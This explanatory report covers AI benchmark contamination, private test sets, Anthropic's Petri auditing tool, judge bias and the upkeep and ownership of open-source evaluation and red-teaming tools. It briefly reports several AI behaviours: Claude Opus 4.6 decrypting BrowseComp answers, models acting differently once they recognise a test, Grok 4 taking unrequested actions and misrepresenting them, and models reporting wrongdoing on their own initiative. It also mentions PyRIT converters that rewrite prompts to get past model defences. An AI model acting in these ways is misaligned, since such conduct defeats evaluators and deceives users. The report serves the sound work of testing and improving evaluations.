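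This can happen without any intention to cheat, because AI companies train on text from the web, where people repost test questions. Models can also find answers during a test. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information online, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the test's answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and programmers' discussions, which a model can find while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

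### Public test sets that wore out

Most of the recent evidence comes from tests of coding and knowledge, not safety. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in public Python projects. A model receives a description of each bug and the code from before it was fixed, and its fix is checked with hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and scores on it became a standard part of model launches. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

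One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recall the tasks. Each model reproduced the original human repair or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's identification number.

The other reason was faulty checks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. One check required a function name that was not in the task description. The flawed tasks made up 16% of the whole set, so a model with no knowledge of the answers might struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so small differences between the leading models could easily reflect what each had memorised.

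OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation and called almost 30% of the tests broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes how Scale AI and a partner, Reflection AI, fixed or retired 480 of the 731 public tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about 50 minutes a task. The companies also blocked the agents' network access so that the agents couldn't download the real repairs. The best agents solved up to 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, which leaves little room to measure further progress among them.

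SWE-Bench Pro's main problem was bad checks, and OpenAI had found much less contamination in it than in the older set. Contamination is easier to isolate in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examined four public base models, which can continue a text but have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with the official answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited several problems from HumanEval, a programming test, in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 test sets, marking every leaked question wrong.

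| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Original average | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the correction is harsh because it gives no credit for leaked questions, many of which the model might have solved anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions, and the correction cut its score from 91.2% to 17.2%, so it must have got roughly 86% of the remaining questions right. If those were new to it, the leak added only about five points to its score, rather than the 74 that the correction removed. They may not have been new, because a model can memorise a question without reciting it. The study is strong evidence that test questions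 got into the training data, but weak evidence that ERNIE is the worst of the four models.

Replacing exposed test questions with new ones helps for a while. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. *TestJack* (2026) describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks written from scratch, and dates the first version to around 1 June 2026. By November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 DeepSWE tasks, but 68.0% of the same tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The alterations may have made the tasks harder, so these drops don't prove that either model had trained on the originals.

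Kimi's behaviour on another test for coding agents is more suspicious. An AI judge counted 9 of 63 tasks on which Kimi stated grading rules it had not been given, and one on which its predecessor did. For a piece of choral music, Kimi listed the exact vocal ranges that a hidden check required, although it might have learned such ranges from music textbooks.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that a score becomes less informative as a test set gets older and more exposed. Most of the remaining information comes from hard questions that have not leaked.

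### Keeping the questions private

OpenAI's answer is to write more tests in private. Secrecy protects the questions, but outsiders then have to trust the holder to write fair ones, mark them correctly and report all the results. Anyone can check public questions. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reported on two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder who ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. They found 63 wrong official answers, which only the test's owner could have caught if MMLU had been secret. The errors affect only 1.2% of the questions, but they could change the ranking of models that score within a point of each other.

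Using private test questions also makes them less private. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, whoever holds the questions has to send them to the developer and rely on it not to keep them.

A test's maker can compromise by delaying publication of the questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a test set whose creator kept the questions and answers off the public web until the set's formal release. This protects the first round of scores but not later ones. A maker can also publish some tasks and withhold the rest. The software company Tessl notes that SWE-Bench Pro's 1,865 original tasks came from public, held-out and commercial code. In the worked example, the contaminated model would score 67% on the public questions but 60% on equally difficult secret ones. With 500 questions in each group, a gap that large would arise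 by chance only about 2% of the time.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that nobody should trust a ranking without an audit trail. The audit trail would include audit results, any unstated requirements that the checks assume, tests for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset. The holder of a private test set could publish much of this without revealing the questions, but outsiders would still have to trust the reported results.

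Whether exposing test questions does harm depends partly on what the test measures. Jay, head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, suggests that people ask before publishing an evaluation whether they would mind AI companies training on it. They might mind if it tests advanced mathematics but welcome the training if it tests moral reasoning under uncertainty. For a safety test, it matters whether the training improves a model's behaviour in general. A model that has only learned to refuse the published requests will pass the test but may still comply with similar ones.

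A private test set can also give a company a modest competitive advantage. The company can measure its progress with questions that its rivals have never trained on and can't use to measure their own progress. But customers have little reason to believe a score they can't check.

### How Petri works

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, contains both a framework and test material. The researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short plain-language description of a situation to test. An auditor model turns this into a scenario and simulates everyone and everything the target (the model under test) interacts with. It writes the user's messages, invents tools such as an email program, and makes up the results when the target uses them. If one approach fails, it can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception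 and flattery, and picks out the most worrying ones for the researcher to read.

In one group of scenarios, the target had a routine job at a fictional company, such as summarising documents for a meeting. The files contained evidence of wrongdoing, which several models tried to report on their own initiative. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, so Anthropic suspected that they were partly following familiar story patterns.

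For the first run, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly lower than OpenAI's GPT-5. The worst models scored about 0.44. Anthropic called the evaluation very provisional because 111 scenarios can't cover many unusual cases and the auditors were imperfect AI models. It considered individual examples of bad behaviour informative regardless of the averages.

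Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for Petri's current version, lists more than 170 built-in seeds. These are public, so a developer could train a model to behave well in exactly those situations, but users can replace them. *Distill to Detect* (2026) looked for odd, hidden preferences in AI models rather than misconduct, so the researchers wrote five new seeds and a new scoring method and left Petri's auditing machinery unchanged.

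### Models that notice the test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to make tests harder to recognise. In one, another model checks each of the auditor's moves before the target receives it and requests a rewrite if the move looks unrealistic. In the other, Anthropic's researchers rewrote the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that hinted at a lack of oversight and making opportunities for misconduct less obvious.

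On Claude models, the check reduced how often the target said it was in a test by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned the test in 20 of 100 conversations would still mention it in about 10 or 11. A model can also notice a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced this silent awareness.

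As a side effect of greater realism, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and the transcripts suggested that some had missed the less obvious opportunities. A lower score could therefore mean that the scenario no longer tested what its author intended. Petri 3.0 takes a different approach with an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can run the target with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use, so the auditor has less to invent.

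### A developer grading its rivals

Anthropic's tool, Petri, ranked Anthropic's model first, which invites suspicion even if nobody did anything wrong. Anthropic chose the scenarios and the traits to score. It had also used similar auditing agents on Claude models before releasing Petri, and models tend to do well on tests their developer has already used to find and fix failures.

The judge model is another possible source of bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open-weight models. All four families' answers got more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The choice of judges changed 18.5% of the head-to-head results, compared with a balanced panel.

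The models in that study were several generations old, and results for newer ones are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test and so the closest comparison to Petri, found that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own families. In *K-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a sibling model second out of nine, while the two other judges ranked it fourth, but Grok 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own work. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found no significant bias among judges towards their own companies, but it studied how models describe their makers' controversies, where a preference for familiar writing may matter less.

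Removing the names from answers doesn't seem to stop judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges showed this preference even when they didn't know who had written the answers. Revealing the names reduced it by about 8%.

Petri 2.0 averages the scores of three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If each judge scored its own family six points too high, averaging would reduce the benefit to two points, but only those three developers' models would get it. The best models in that round were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, whose developers had supplied two of the three judges and both auditors. Grok 4, from xAI, stood out for deceiving users. Bias is unlikely to explain all of that, because Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Grok repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them.

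A developer's own test doesn't always favour the developer. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a rival's model led with 92.4% in December 2026. Grading simple questions with definite answers also leaves a judge much less discretion than rating a model for deception.

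Because Anthropic published Petri, a rival that thinks its score is unfair can run the same scenarios with a different judge, or write its own scenarios and publish the results. It can also use Petri to find and fix its models' faults. A good ranking may have helped Anthropic's reputation, but releasing the tool made it easier for rivals to challenge that ranking and reduce any advantage it brought.

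### A shared format for results

The same model can get very different scores on the same test when it is run with different evaluation frameworks. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one framework and 48.8 with another. That 14.9-point gap is more than twice the seven points that leaked questions added in the worked example.

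Every Eval Ever is a common format for recording evaluation results and a public collection of records in that format. Each record has fields for who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose and how to interpret the score. It can also identify the tester as the model's developer or an independent party. Contributors can attach the individual questions and answers. Programs convert logs into the format from Inspect and two other popular frameworks, HELM and lm-eval-harness.

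By May 2026, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 test sets, and its sources used 31 formats. Translating each format directly into all the others would take 930 converters, but translating each into a common format takes only 31. Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. They estimate that repeating the runs in the collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

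Individual answers can reveal faults that an average score hides. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some of HELM's published tests, they found that the official records for one group of models contained empty replies, which had scored zero. The same models produced answers on the researchers' own machines, so the official averages alone made a technical failure look like a lack of ability.

The format can't restore information that nobody recorded, and in 98% of the results, the service that ran the model is missing or unknown. Question-by-question answers make contamination easier to look for, but good records don't remove it. Attaching those answers to a record also publishes the questions, which conflicts with private testing.

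The collection may affect competition among developers mainly by making it harder for them to advertise only their best score. It keeps conflicting results, so customers and rivals can compare both LLaMA scores.

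## How outside contributors change a tool's quality

A long list of contributors doesn't show that they improved a tool. Outsiders mostly widen what an open-source tool covers by adding tests, attacks and connections to other products. The maker's own staff usually write most of the core and also have to review outsiders' contributions. Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, grew until its maintainers could no longer keep up with the reviews, and in 2026 they closed it to most outside code.

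### What makes a tool mature

A mature tool is correct, stable, well documented, secure and reliably maintained. A bank choosing an evaluation framework could check seven things.

| Quality | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Correct results | Run a test whose score is already known and compare |
| Stable versions | Install an update and see whether old tests still run and give the same scores |
| Coverage | List the harms, languages and kinds of system it can test |
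| Documentation | Ask a newcomer to install and run it without help |
| Speed of repair | Measure the time from a fault report to a fix, counting faults that are still open |
| Security | Find out who reviews changes and how to report a weakness privately |
| Dependence on a few people | Work out how much of the recent work the busiest one or two people did |

Improving one of these can make another worse. For example, a new test adds coverage, but someone then has to keep it correct and repair it when other software changes.

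Popularity figures are easier to find but much less useful. In November 2026, Agent Security Index counted 26,998 GitHub stars for the red-teaming tool Promptfoo and 3,209 for Inspect. Promptfoo is for ordinary developers, who far outnumber professional evaluators, so the gap is poor evidence of which tool gives more accurate results. Download counts are no better as evidence of quality, since LLM Guard is popular but now abandoned.

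A contributor count gives someone who fixed one broken link the same weight as someone who wrote half the program. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, recorded 442 commits (saved changes to the code) to Microsoft's red-teaming tool PyRIT in the year to May 2025. They came from 66 people, 38 of whom made only one commit each. Those 38 were more than half of the contributors but made only 9% of the commits.

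Even makers' own labels for a tool's maturity are unreliable, because makers may never update them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, publishes an evaluation framework called lm-evaluation-harness. The framework's package page, *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), still labels it "Alpha", which normally means an early trial version, although the project is more than five years old.

### How a new test got into Inspect Evals

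Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, created Inspect Evals with AISI and Canada's Vector Institute. Three of the collection's maintainers described in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) how they handled contributions in its first eight months, when it grew to more than 70 evaluations. Most of the work was rewriting tests from research papers for Inspect.

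Suppose a volunteer wanted to add a test of whether an AI agent will help with fraud. She would join a group of five to ten engineers who worked for five weeks under one project manager. After an introductory week, she would write a plan explaining what the test covered, how it scored answers and how she would check it. The manager and another volunteer would review the plan before she wrote the code, so that she didn't spend weeks building the wrong thing, and then review a draft of the code.

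Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's tests on part of the data. Automated tests checked that the basic functions worked. Someone read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. Reading the logs can also reveal when a model earns points by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Finally, a leading model's score on the test had to come within 5% of the score from the original version. Larger gaps were fairly common and needed investigation. Researchers often leave out details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, so a volunteer could copy the published method faithfully and still get a different score.

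This system increased coverage quickly. The collection had more than 90 evaluations by September 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026. (AISI's figure of more than 200 probably counts the separate tasks within them.) The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also based its version of a hacking test on the one in Inspect Evals, according to an AISI researcher whom Arcadia Impact quoted in a funding request. The programme produced at least one maintainer, an engineer who joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and was the project's main senior engineer by January 2025.

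### What the checks could miss

Running a whole test on a leading model can be expensive, so contributors often ran a random sample of it, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this made the results noisier and could miss rare but important cases.

The noise is large compared with a tolerance of 5%. Suppose a model scored 60% on an original test of 1,000 questions, and the volunteer runs a perfect copy on 100 of them, chosen at random. Even if the model answers every question as before, her score will differ from 60% by more than five percentage points about a quarter of the time. If her copy instead had a fault that would lower the score on the full test to 52%, her score on 100 questions would still fall within five points of 60% about 30% of the time. The check would therefore raise quite a few false alarms and miss some serious faults.

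Running the same 100 questions several times averages out the model's randomness, but the sample may still be easier or harder than the whole test. Comparing the old and new results question by question is better because it removes the effect of the sample's difficulty. Abbas and colleagues use this paired comparison to tell two models apart. A volunteer can use it only if the original researchers published the model's individual answers, and many publish only the average score.

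Checks also go out of date, so the maintainers had to repeat the manual ones whenever somebody changed an evaluation. At $100 each, rechecking 120 evaluations costs $12,000 for one model, or $144,000 a year if done monthly, not counting anyone's time. Three months of monthly checks would cost $36,000, about half of the £53,000 that Inspect Evals expected to receive from AISI for September to November 2025.

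By then the maintainers were short of time. Arcadia Impact, which ran the project, had promised contributors a first response within three days and further responses within 24 hours. It calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to meet these targets in more than 80% of cases, but expected to have fewer than 45. It had asked for enough money to double its staff from 1.5 full-time posts to three, but a smaller budget and a new tax requirement cut the staff to 1.2. The growing number of contributors made the shortage worse because each contribution needed a review.

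Staff at AISI and CAISI noticed the effects and told Arcadia Impact that they ran their own quality checks because they didn't trust some of the evaluations. Some tests crashed, while others ran normally but gave misleading scores because their tools were badly configured. Some evaluations stopped working when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, updated one of its software packages. Arcadia Impact collected these complaints while asking donors for $50,000, so it had a reason to stress the need. But a maintainer has little to gain from exaggerating how unreliable its own product is, and donors gave the full amount.

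### Why the project stopped taking new code

Inspect Evals' maintainers tried to raise quality by asking more of contributors. Their *Evaluation Checklist* required each new evaluation to come with a summary of a quality review, a report on whether it measured what it was supposed to, and an analysis of the transcripts from every model tested. They warned that this was a lot to do by hand and recommended using AI agents.

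On 8 May 2026, the Inspect Evals maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations. An author now keeps the code in their own repository and sends Inspect Evals a short file that points to it, and Inspect Evals adds the evaluation to a public register. The maintainers give two reasons for the change in *About the Register*.

The first problem was that the collection could not be both stable and easy to use. All the evaluations came in one package and shared the same supporting software, so two evaluations that needed different versions of a program could not both work. Users now install each registered evaluation separately, so an update to one can't break another.

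The second is that thorough checks discouraged people from contributing. The maintainers had found no other way to guarantee quality, but checking every submission this thoroughly took too much effort from both maintainers and contributors.

Registration is much easier. Each entry is "pinned" to one version of the author's code, so the author can't quietly change what users receive. Automated checks confirm that this version exists and that the entry is complete. Anthropic's model Claude then reads the code to see whether the test looks runnable and matches its description, and whether it contains anything obviously dangerous. The old quality guidelines are now voluntary, but Inspect Evals planned to show how well each entry follows them so that users can decide how much that matters to them.

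By 25 September 2026, the maintainers had also restricted changes to the older evaluations, accepting code only from contributors they had approved (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, 2026). Anyone else who finds a fault can describe it and upload the logs that show it. The maintainers did not explain this rule on the package's page, but it makes sense for a small team. A log is good evidence of a real fault, and someone who knows the code may be able to fix it faster than they could check a stranger's repair.

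The older evaluations in Inspect Evals still work as before, and the maintainers have kept improving them, so it would be too harsh to call all this a failure. In September 2026 the package did not support the newest version of the programming language Python. Two months and eight version numbers later, all but one of the evaluations could run on it, according to UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Helm, a widely used tool for installing software on groups of servers, also began with one shared collection and replaced it with a central list of packages that their authors maintain.

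For new evaluations, though, users have lost the assurance that someone other than the author has compared the results with the original. They now often have to rely on the author, and Arcadia Impact had itself observed that authors have too little incentive to spend time on quality checks. The register could easily grow to several times the size of the old collection while the average evaluation in it becomes less trustworthy. How much this matters depends largely on whether users look at the quality information before they run a test.

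### Who does the work on three other tools

Outsiders may do little of the work, even on a popular tool. Examples are EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and two red-teaming tools, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT.

| Tool | Repository created | Recent release | Who made most of the commits | Open reports and proposed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | August 2020 | 0.4.12, May 2026 | Four people made about 1,700, and more than 100 others made one each | 628 (September 2025) |
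| garak | May 2023 | 0.17.1, October 2026 | One person made about 74% of 1,287 | 351 (May 2025) |
| PyRIT | December 2023 | 1.1.0, September 2026 | Six Microsoft employees made 65% of 442 in a year | 89 (September 2025) |

The figures for commits and open items come from Ecosyste.ms. Its score for garak, which is one minus the busiest contributor's share of commits, was 0.264, so that person made about 73.6% of the commits. PyRIT's six busiest contributors all have clear links to Microsoft. Five co-wrote the 2024 paper *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues), whose 20 authors are all from Microsoft, and the sixth used a Microsoft email address.

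The garak figure seems to conflict with what two of its developers, Derczynski and Galinkin, told a security conference in August 2024. In *Garak*, they said that community contributions played a big part in the project, and pointed to the more than 300 members of its online chat group. Both could be true, because someone who suggests a new attack in a chat helps without making a commit, and commits vary greatly in size. The project has also attracted more people since then, and Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* listed 99 contributors in 2026. Depending so heavily on one person was still risky, though less so for garak than for a volunteer project, because NVIDIA can pay somebody else to take over.

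The harness has the widest range of outside contributors. Ecosyste.ms lists contributors with email addresses from Intel, IBM, Red Hat, Meta and Cohere, several of which compete with one another. But each of these contributors made only one commit.

### What outsiders add

PyRIT's release notes make it possible to compare the work of newcomers and staff. In version 0.9.0, from May 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit* names seven first-time contributors. One was a Microsoft author of the PyRIT paper. The other six added:

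- a set of test prompts in several languages
- two "converters", which rewrite a prompt in the hope of getting past a model's defences (one makes the text look garbled)
- three small repairs, including one to a broken link in the documentation.

Meanwhile, Microsoft's regular developers changed how PyRIT records attack results, connects to websites and combines scores. Someone can add a converter without understanding the rest of the program, but a mistake in the scoring code could spoil every user's results.

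Small additions still matter for a red-teaming tool, because a weakness goes unnoticed if nobody thinks to test for it. A contributor who speaks a language that none of Microsoft's staff speak might find attacks the staff would have missed. Outsiders therefore probably improve coverage more than their share of commits suggests.

Reviewing outside contributions takes Microsoft's time, however. In the year to September 2025, PyRIT received 852 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The six busiest Microsoft employees opened 477 of them, and everyone else, including some of their colleagues, opened 375. If each of those 375 took an hour to review, the reviews would fill ten weeks of full-time work. Microsoft has to weigh that time against the work the contributions save.

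### How quickly the projects change and repair their tools

PyRIT's developers closed the average pull request in about five days and the average issue (a fault report or feature request) in about 22. Garak's developers took an average of 21 days to close a pull request and five months to close an issue in mid-2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA / garak issue stats*. These averages leave out everything still open, so a project that never dealt with its hardest faults could look fast. Many issues also aren't faults. Of PyRIT's 180 issues in the year to September 2025, only 11 were labeled "bug", and three of its own developers opened 100.

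Garak's history suggests that pull requests can take longer to close when a tool has more contributors. When the project still belonged to a developer's personal account, 16 people had opened pull requests, which took an average of four days to close (Ecosyste.ms, *GitHub / leondz / garak issue stats*). By mid-2025, 35 people had opened them, and the average was 21 days. The number of comments on each pull request had nearly doubled, as one would expect if newcomers' work needed more discussion. But part of the increase in closing time comes from old requests that were still open at the first count and so were not included in its average. The tool had also become larger, which makes any change harder to check.

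Developers may handle urgent faults faster. In August 2025, a user reported a possible fault in the part of garak that uses one model to judge another's answers. The developers confirmed the fault and closed the report within nine days, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests*.

Frequent releases bring improvements sooner but can make a tool less stable. PyRIT's versions 0.7.0, 0.8.0 and 0.9.0 came out within eight weeks in spring 2025, and each contained at least one change that could stop users' own programs from working. Microsoft marked these changes as "breaking" in the release notes, which warned users before they updated. An outside contributor wrote one of the breaking changes, which improved a method for hiding data in text. Some time in the following year, PyRIT passed version 1.0, the point at which developers by convention start to promise more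 stability.

The LM Evaluation Harness changes more slowly now, with releases in February and May 2026. Its maintainers ask anyone who proposes a new test to run it on a publicly available model and compare the score with published results, according to the contributors' guide. This resembles the final check at Inspect Evals, without the five weeks of supervision. It is a sensible minimum because the harness's users often compare their scores with those in other people's papers.

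### When AI writes the contributions

AI has made code much easier to write, but the maintainers of a project with too few reviewers may not welcome more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

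This is encouraging, but the number of mistakes can still rise with the number of changes. A company that reverses 2% of its changes reverses two out of 100 and four out of 200. Somebody also has to notice a fault before the change can be reversed, and a slightly wrong test score is harder to notice than a crash. The developers in the study were employees who knew the company's software and would have to deal with the consequences of bad code. A stranger can send an open-source project code they don't understand and never reply to a question about it.

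Even good contributions can overwhelm a small team. Suppose a project receives 15 pull requests a week and its maintainers can review 20. If AI doubles submissions to 30, ten go unreviewed each week, and the backlog reaches 520 in a year. The maintainers then have to reject work without reading it, review it less carefully or restrict who may submit it. Inspect Evals has restricted who may submit work, though AI-written code may or may not have been the reason.

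Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages contributors to use coding agents, provided a person reviews and tests the code before submitting it. Agents may open pull requests only as drafts. Contributors must also write their own replies to the maintainers, who do not want to talk to an AI that isn't labelled as one. These rules make contributors, rather than maintainers, do the first round of checking. But maintainers can't easily tell whether someone has followed them, so approving contributors in advance is easier to enforce.

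Other projects worry about losing future maintainers. The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches programming to researchers, marks some simple tasks as "good first issues" so that newcomers can learn by doing them. Its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* rejects AI-generated solutions to these tasks because nobody learns anything from them. PyRIT's developers put the same label on 41 issues in the year to September 2025. If agents solve such tasks within minutes, PyRIT gets its converters sooner but may end up with fewer people who understand the program.

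AI can also do some of the reviewing, as Claude does for the register. It can read far more code than a small team and check for missing documentation without tiring. But somebody still has to run a new evaluation on a model and compare the result with the original to find out whether it gives the right score, and cheaper code doesn't reduce that $100 cost.

### Compromised packages

Anyone who installs a package runs its authors' code on their own machine, which is a particular concern with AI safety tools because of what they handle. Evaluation frameworks use the access keys for paid AI services, and Inspect Evals suggests storing these in a settings file in the user's working folder. Someone who tampered with a bank's guardrail could copy its customers' messages or let chosen attacks through.

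An attacker could persuade a maintainer to accept a harmful change, or steal the maintainer's password and publish a false version of the package. They could also tamper with another program that the package relies on. The maintainers might then pass the problem on to their users even if they reviewed every change to their own code.

The best-known attack by an open-source contributor targeted XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer discovered that it contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. The person who planted it had spent about two years making useful contributions and had become one of the project's maintainers, so a list of approved contributors would not have kept them out. They hid part of the harmful code in files that looked like test data. Evaluation packages also contain a lot of test data, and few reviewers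 read all of it.

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a popular evaluation project, scored 5.8 out of 10 in an automated security rating from August 2025, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The rating found no known unfixed weaknesses, and a second person had approved 22 of the 30 changes it examined. But the project had no published policy for reporting security problems. It also had not pinned any of the outside components it uses to test and publish the package, so it would have automatically picked up a version that an attacker had altered. Ratings like this measure good habits, and a project with a poor score may never be attacked. The project may have improved its practices since then.

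The Inspect Evals register deals with some of these risks. Claude looks for code that steals passwords, uses the machine to mine cryptocurrency or lets a model run programs outside a sandbox. If it finds any, it blocks the entry until the author fixes the code or a maintainer overrules Claude. Pinning ensures that users get the version that Claude examined. But an evaluation usually installs other programs too, and their versions can still change unless the author has also pinned them.

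A bank can protect itself in a similar way by staying with a version it has tested and examining each new one before switching. This gives other people time to discover a harmful release, but it also delays the bank's security fixes.

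## Who controls a tool after its release

An open-source licence lets a bank keep using a version it has tested, and the tool's maker cannot withdraw that right, even by closing down or selling the project. But the licence gives the bank no say over the next version. Whoever controls the project decides which changes go in, which features stay out of the free edition and when support ends.

In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) call the freedom to use a technology "access rights" and the power to decide its future "control rights". A company can sell or give away control without changing anyone's access.

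Control matters most to companies that have built something that works only with the tool. If a security firm spends a year connecting its product to a guardrail toolkit and the toolkit's owner then stops supporting the connection, that work is worth very little. Economists call this danger hold-up, and their theory predicts that companies that fear it will invest less. A bank that only runs the toolkit has less to fear, because its current copy will keep working.

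### What a fork can protect

A fork can keep a tool maintained after its owner abandons it, as happened with LLM Guard. The tool's MIT licence allowed other programmers to continue the work, and their fork, LLM Guard Rails, has released new versions with security fixes. One fix updates the component that removes personal data from messages, to close a publicly listed weakness.

Existing users don't get these fixes automatically. The fork has a different package name, so a bank whose software installs LLM Guard will keep getting the abandoned version until a programmer changes the package name in that software. The bank also has to decide whether to trust the fork's maintainers with code that reads its customers' messages.

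A fork also starts without the owner's hosted service or private data. This is a bigger problem for a guardrail than for an evaluation framework, because guardrails go out of date faster. The possibility of a fork can still discourage an owner from making a tool worse, but only if somebody is willing to pay for the fork's upkeep.

### How OpenAI came to own Promptfoo

Promptfoo is a more important case, because a leading AI laboratory bought it while it was still growing. Ian Webster wrote the tool in his spare time while leading language-model engineering at the chat company Discord. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he had found that older security scanners couldn't detect problems such as a chatbot promising a customer something it had no authority to offer. He founded a company with Michael D'Angelo in 2024 and raised about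 $23.4 million from investors.

The company used an open-core model. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes a free program under the MIT licence that includes every evaluation feature, connections to all the supported models and red-teaming up to a limit. Developers could install it within minutes and run it on their own computers. Some of their employers later paid for the company's enterprise product, so the free program brought in customers much as a sales team would.

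On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that do office work, so that customers could test agents for data leaks, misuse of tools and other faults. Neither company disclosed the price. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project, and The Next Web reported that this included keeping the current licence. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders Webster and D'Angelo added that the tool would continue to support many companies' models.

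OpenAI seems to have kept these promises so far. In April 2026, Promptfoo's project page described the tool as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, and showed 8,187 commits. A copy of Promptfoo from August included the same statement and had 8,699 commits. The 512 additional commits show that work on the tool continued, but not whether it improved.

The promises matter because the MIT licence would let OpenAI release later versions under a closed licence. OpenAI could also keep the MIT licence but put most new features into Frontier. That would technically honour the promise, but the free edition would fall behind. TinyFish, a software vendor that commented on the sale in its newsletter, noted that OpenAI had announced no separation between the open project and its commercial product.

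Even before OpenAI bought it, Promptfoo had a reason to reserve some features for paying customers. But it could profit from customers whichever AI model they used. OpenAI earns more if customers also use Frontier and OpenAI's models, so it has less reason to improve the parts of Promptfoo that help people use competing models.

### What the user counts measure

Published figures for Promptfoo's users range from 100,000 to 350,000 developers, partly because they count different things. The Next Web gave 125,000 when it reported the sale, but that figure dates from July 2025, when Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack* that more than 125,000 developers "use our open source framework". Insight Partners' press release for the same investment, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025),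 gave the number as "over 100,000".

The 350,000 figure comes from the founders' announcement of the sale in March 2026. It counts everyone who had ever used the tool, and the founders put monthly active users at 130,000. If the 125,000 in 2025 was also a running total, the total nearly tripled in eight months, but if it counted monthly users, use grew by only 4%.

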